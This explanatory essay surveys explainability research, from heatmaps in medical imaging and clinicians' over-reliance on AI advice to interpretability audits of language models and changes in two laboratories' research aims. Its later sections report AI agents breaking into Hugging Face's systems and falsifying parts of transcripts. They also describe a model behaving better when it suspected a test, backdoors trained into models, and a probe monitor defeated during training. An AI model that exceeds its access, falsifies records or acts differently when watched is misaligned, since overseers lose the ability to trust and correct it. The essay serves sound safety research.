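Heatmaps helped most with the husky classifier, which relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A heatmap can reveal this immediately because it shows where the evidence is. Heatmaps were no real help in the ImageNet task, where the classifier had mislabelled half of the images. When two classes differ in the colour or texture of the same object, a heatmap that highlights the object doesn't show what the network detected there.

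Colin and colleagues found that no measure of faithfulness predicted whether an explanation method would help people. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a heatmap located the object and how confident people were in the prediction.

### Trials with clinicians

Many medical trials compare doctors who have an AI tool and its explanations with doctors who have neither, so any gain could come from the prediction alone. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports such a trial with kidney specialists and obstetricians. Accuracy was 10% higher with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.619), and the doctors took about as long per case. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a better design that reveals information in stages to measure the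 effect of the prediction separately from the added effect of its explanation.

Trust and accuracy can also change separately. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. Some gains in accuracy were small, such as a rise from 78.8% to 80.9% in one study of example-based explanations. Some of the larger gains again came from comparisons with clinicians working without AI. In one neurosurgical study, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with a tool that included SmoothGrad maps, but this doesn't show how much the maps contributed.

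Heatmaps led to more false diagnoses than any other type of explanation in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026). Physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type, and across all types, half of them trusted the incorrect diagnoses. The best type combined a box around the suspicious area with a written report, but even then 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. With only two cases per type, the ranking could depend heavily on which cases the researchers chose.

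Other trials were more favourable. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones than clinicians who saw none. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites two more studies. Prinster and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists did better with explanations of the individual image than with typical examples of a disease. Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit.

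### Why people follow wrong advice

A justification can make people more likely to accept a model's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with advice from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the advice 92% of the time without a citation and 35% of the time with one.

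If those rates hold elsewhere, adding citations corrects 43 more errors per 100 cases in which only the model is right and causes 57 more per 100 cases in which only the physician is right. Citations would then reduce errors overall only if the first kind of case outnumbers the second by more than about four to three. The answers with citations may also have been more persuasive for other reasons, so the citations may not account for the whole effect.

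Heatmaps can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose a network wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and highlights a shadow on the lung. The doctor can see the shadow and may take that as a reason to accept the diagnosis, but a heatmap for a tumour might highlight the same place. Elisha and colleagues point out that users often want to know why a network chose one class rather than another, which most heatmaps don't show.

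Checking an explanation also takes effort. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found very reassuring. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* notes that clinicians can express scepticism about AI advice and still follow it, so asking them whether they trust a tool may not reveal over-reliance. The paper also cites a 2021 study in which people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think first.

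### Faults that heatmaps exposed

Developers use explanations differently, to find out whether a model works for the wrong reasons. In the best-known case, from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier trained on a standard set of photographs. For many pictures of horses, the relevance fell on a copyright tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, so the classifier had learned to use it. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

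The classifier that relied on tags in the photographs was an older design, not a deep network. A deep network that did about as well on horses relied mainly on the horse and its rider. Test accuracy couldn't reveal this difference because the test photographs had tags too. The researchers also grouped similar heatmaps automatically, so that a person could look at a few groups instead of thousands of images.

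Zech and colleagues found a comparable problem in 2018 in networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Heatmaps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image, which can differ between hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital and 1.2% of those from another source. Ranking X-rays by source alone placed a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia 86% of the time. A network trained on both sources scored 93.1% on this measure with new images from the same sources, but 81.5% with images from a third hospital. This drop is stronger evidence of a problem than the heatmaps are, though the heatmaps suggested a cause.

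Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven were significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings with complex shapes, so a doctor who used such a map to find a small lesion could look in the wrong place.

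A heatmap may also differ from radiologists' judgments because the network relies on something like a hospital's marker. In a later experiment by Akter and colleagues, heatmaps that located brain tumours better were not clearly more faithful to the network.

The horse and X-ray cases show that heatmaps can lead people to real faults, but not how often they do. If 100 teams examined faulty models and only the five that found the fault published, readers would see five successes and no failures. Adebayo and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by planting known faults in image classifiers. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when users didn't know what fault to look for, especially if it involved a cue that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also suggest that a model relied on a planted cue when it did not. So a developer who finds nothing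 suspicious in a set of heatmaps has learned little about whether the model is sound.

### Audits of language models

A language model can behave well in tests and badly in use, so auditors want evidence beyond its answers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons can provide that evidence, having argued in their first study that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers thought. In the second study, they or a Claude agent chose neurons based on what activates each one and what it adds to the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text.

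The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. So they are most useful when an auditor has no labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to a model's activations also changed its behaviour about as well as methods that need training.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into the model, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. The comparison requires the weights of both models, which outside auditors often don't have.

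The same tools exposed a problem with "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods tested made models answer fewer questions about cyberattacks correctly, but appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who looked only at the lower test score could release a model from which someone might still recover that knowledge.

Anthropic has used interpretability methods to audit models before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into text. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and confirmed these cases with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents looked for a fault that researchers had trained into a model. Agents with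 the translation tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the training data.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an earlier audit, of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then looked for directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion and steered the model away from them. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% with some directions, though most settings gave 0–5%. Random directions had no such effect. Even the highest rate was no worse than the previous model's rate of about 11%.

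The experiment shows that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the test, but researchers disagree about why. Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that the model had deliberately chosen the most ethical action to pass. The change in behaviour after steering fits both accounts.

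Auditors don't always get to use interpretability tools. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry notes that METR's report never mentions activations or interpretability, and that the investigators could not run the main model. Activations might have provided evidence that did not depend on what the agents wrote.

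### Two laboratories change their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and would instead choose practical safety problems and measure its progress on them. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change partly to the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. The team had tried to reduce reconstruction error while using few features, but didn't know how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. It learned much more from practical tasks, such as the test in which ordinary probes beat autoencoder features at detecting harmful prompts.

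The team now favours "proxy tasks", which give measurable results and stand in for a larger goal. One example is making a model behave in tests as it would in real use. Success on a good proxy task would convince researchers that they had made progress on the larger goal. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with enough time, and they don't want everyone to stop doing it.

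Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic has to investigate real misbehaviour, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems, and these investigations often depend on knowing what a model was computing when it acted.

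Another reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute also expects that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

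Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs while people use its models. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but they can be useful alongside other monitors that make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 20% of attacks will together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if both miss the same attacks. Developers also have to protect the monitors. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe ended up detecting nothing, although this required access to the probe or control over the model's training.

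### The case for full explanations

A monitor looks for particular signs of trouble, so finding none doesn't prove a model is safe. A more complete explanation could let developers set limits on what a model might do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that without such limits, companies can't use AI where a few mistakes would be very harmful. He adds that the law requires decisions to be explainable in some areas, such as mortgage lending.

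Some critics of the change think that practical tests will favour the wrong research. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability tools need a lot of resources and have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it improves understanding. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. But work on sparse autoencoders shows the opposite risk, that researchers can improve a technical score for a long time without learning whether their tool is useful.

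How much to invest in full explanations also depends on whether they are achievable. According to a summary of podcast host Wiblin's interview with Nanda, Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Cammarata is much more optimistic, partly because AI agents can test explanations of neurons on a large scale. His best example so far is his retrained image classifier, which he feels he mostly understands. However, it is far simpler than the language models that laboratories need to audit.
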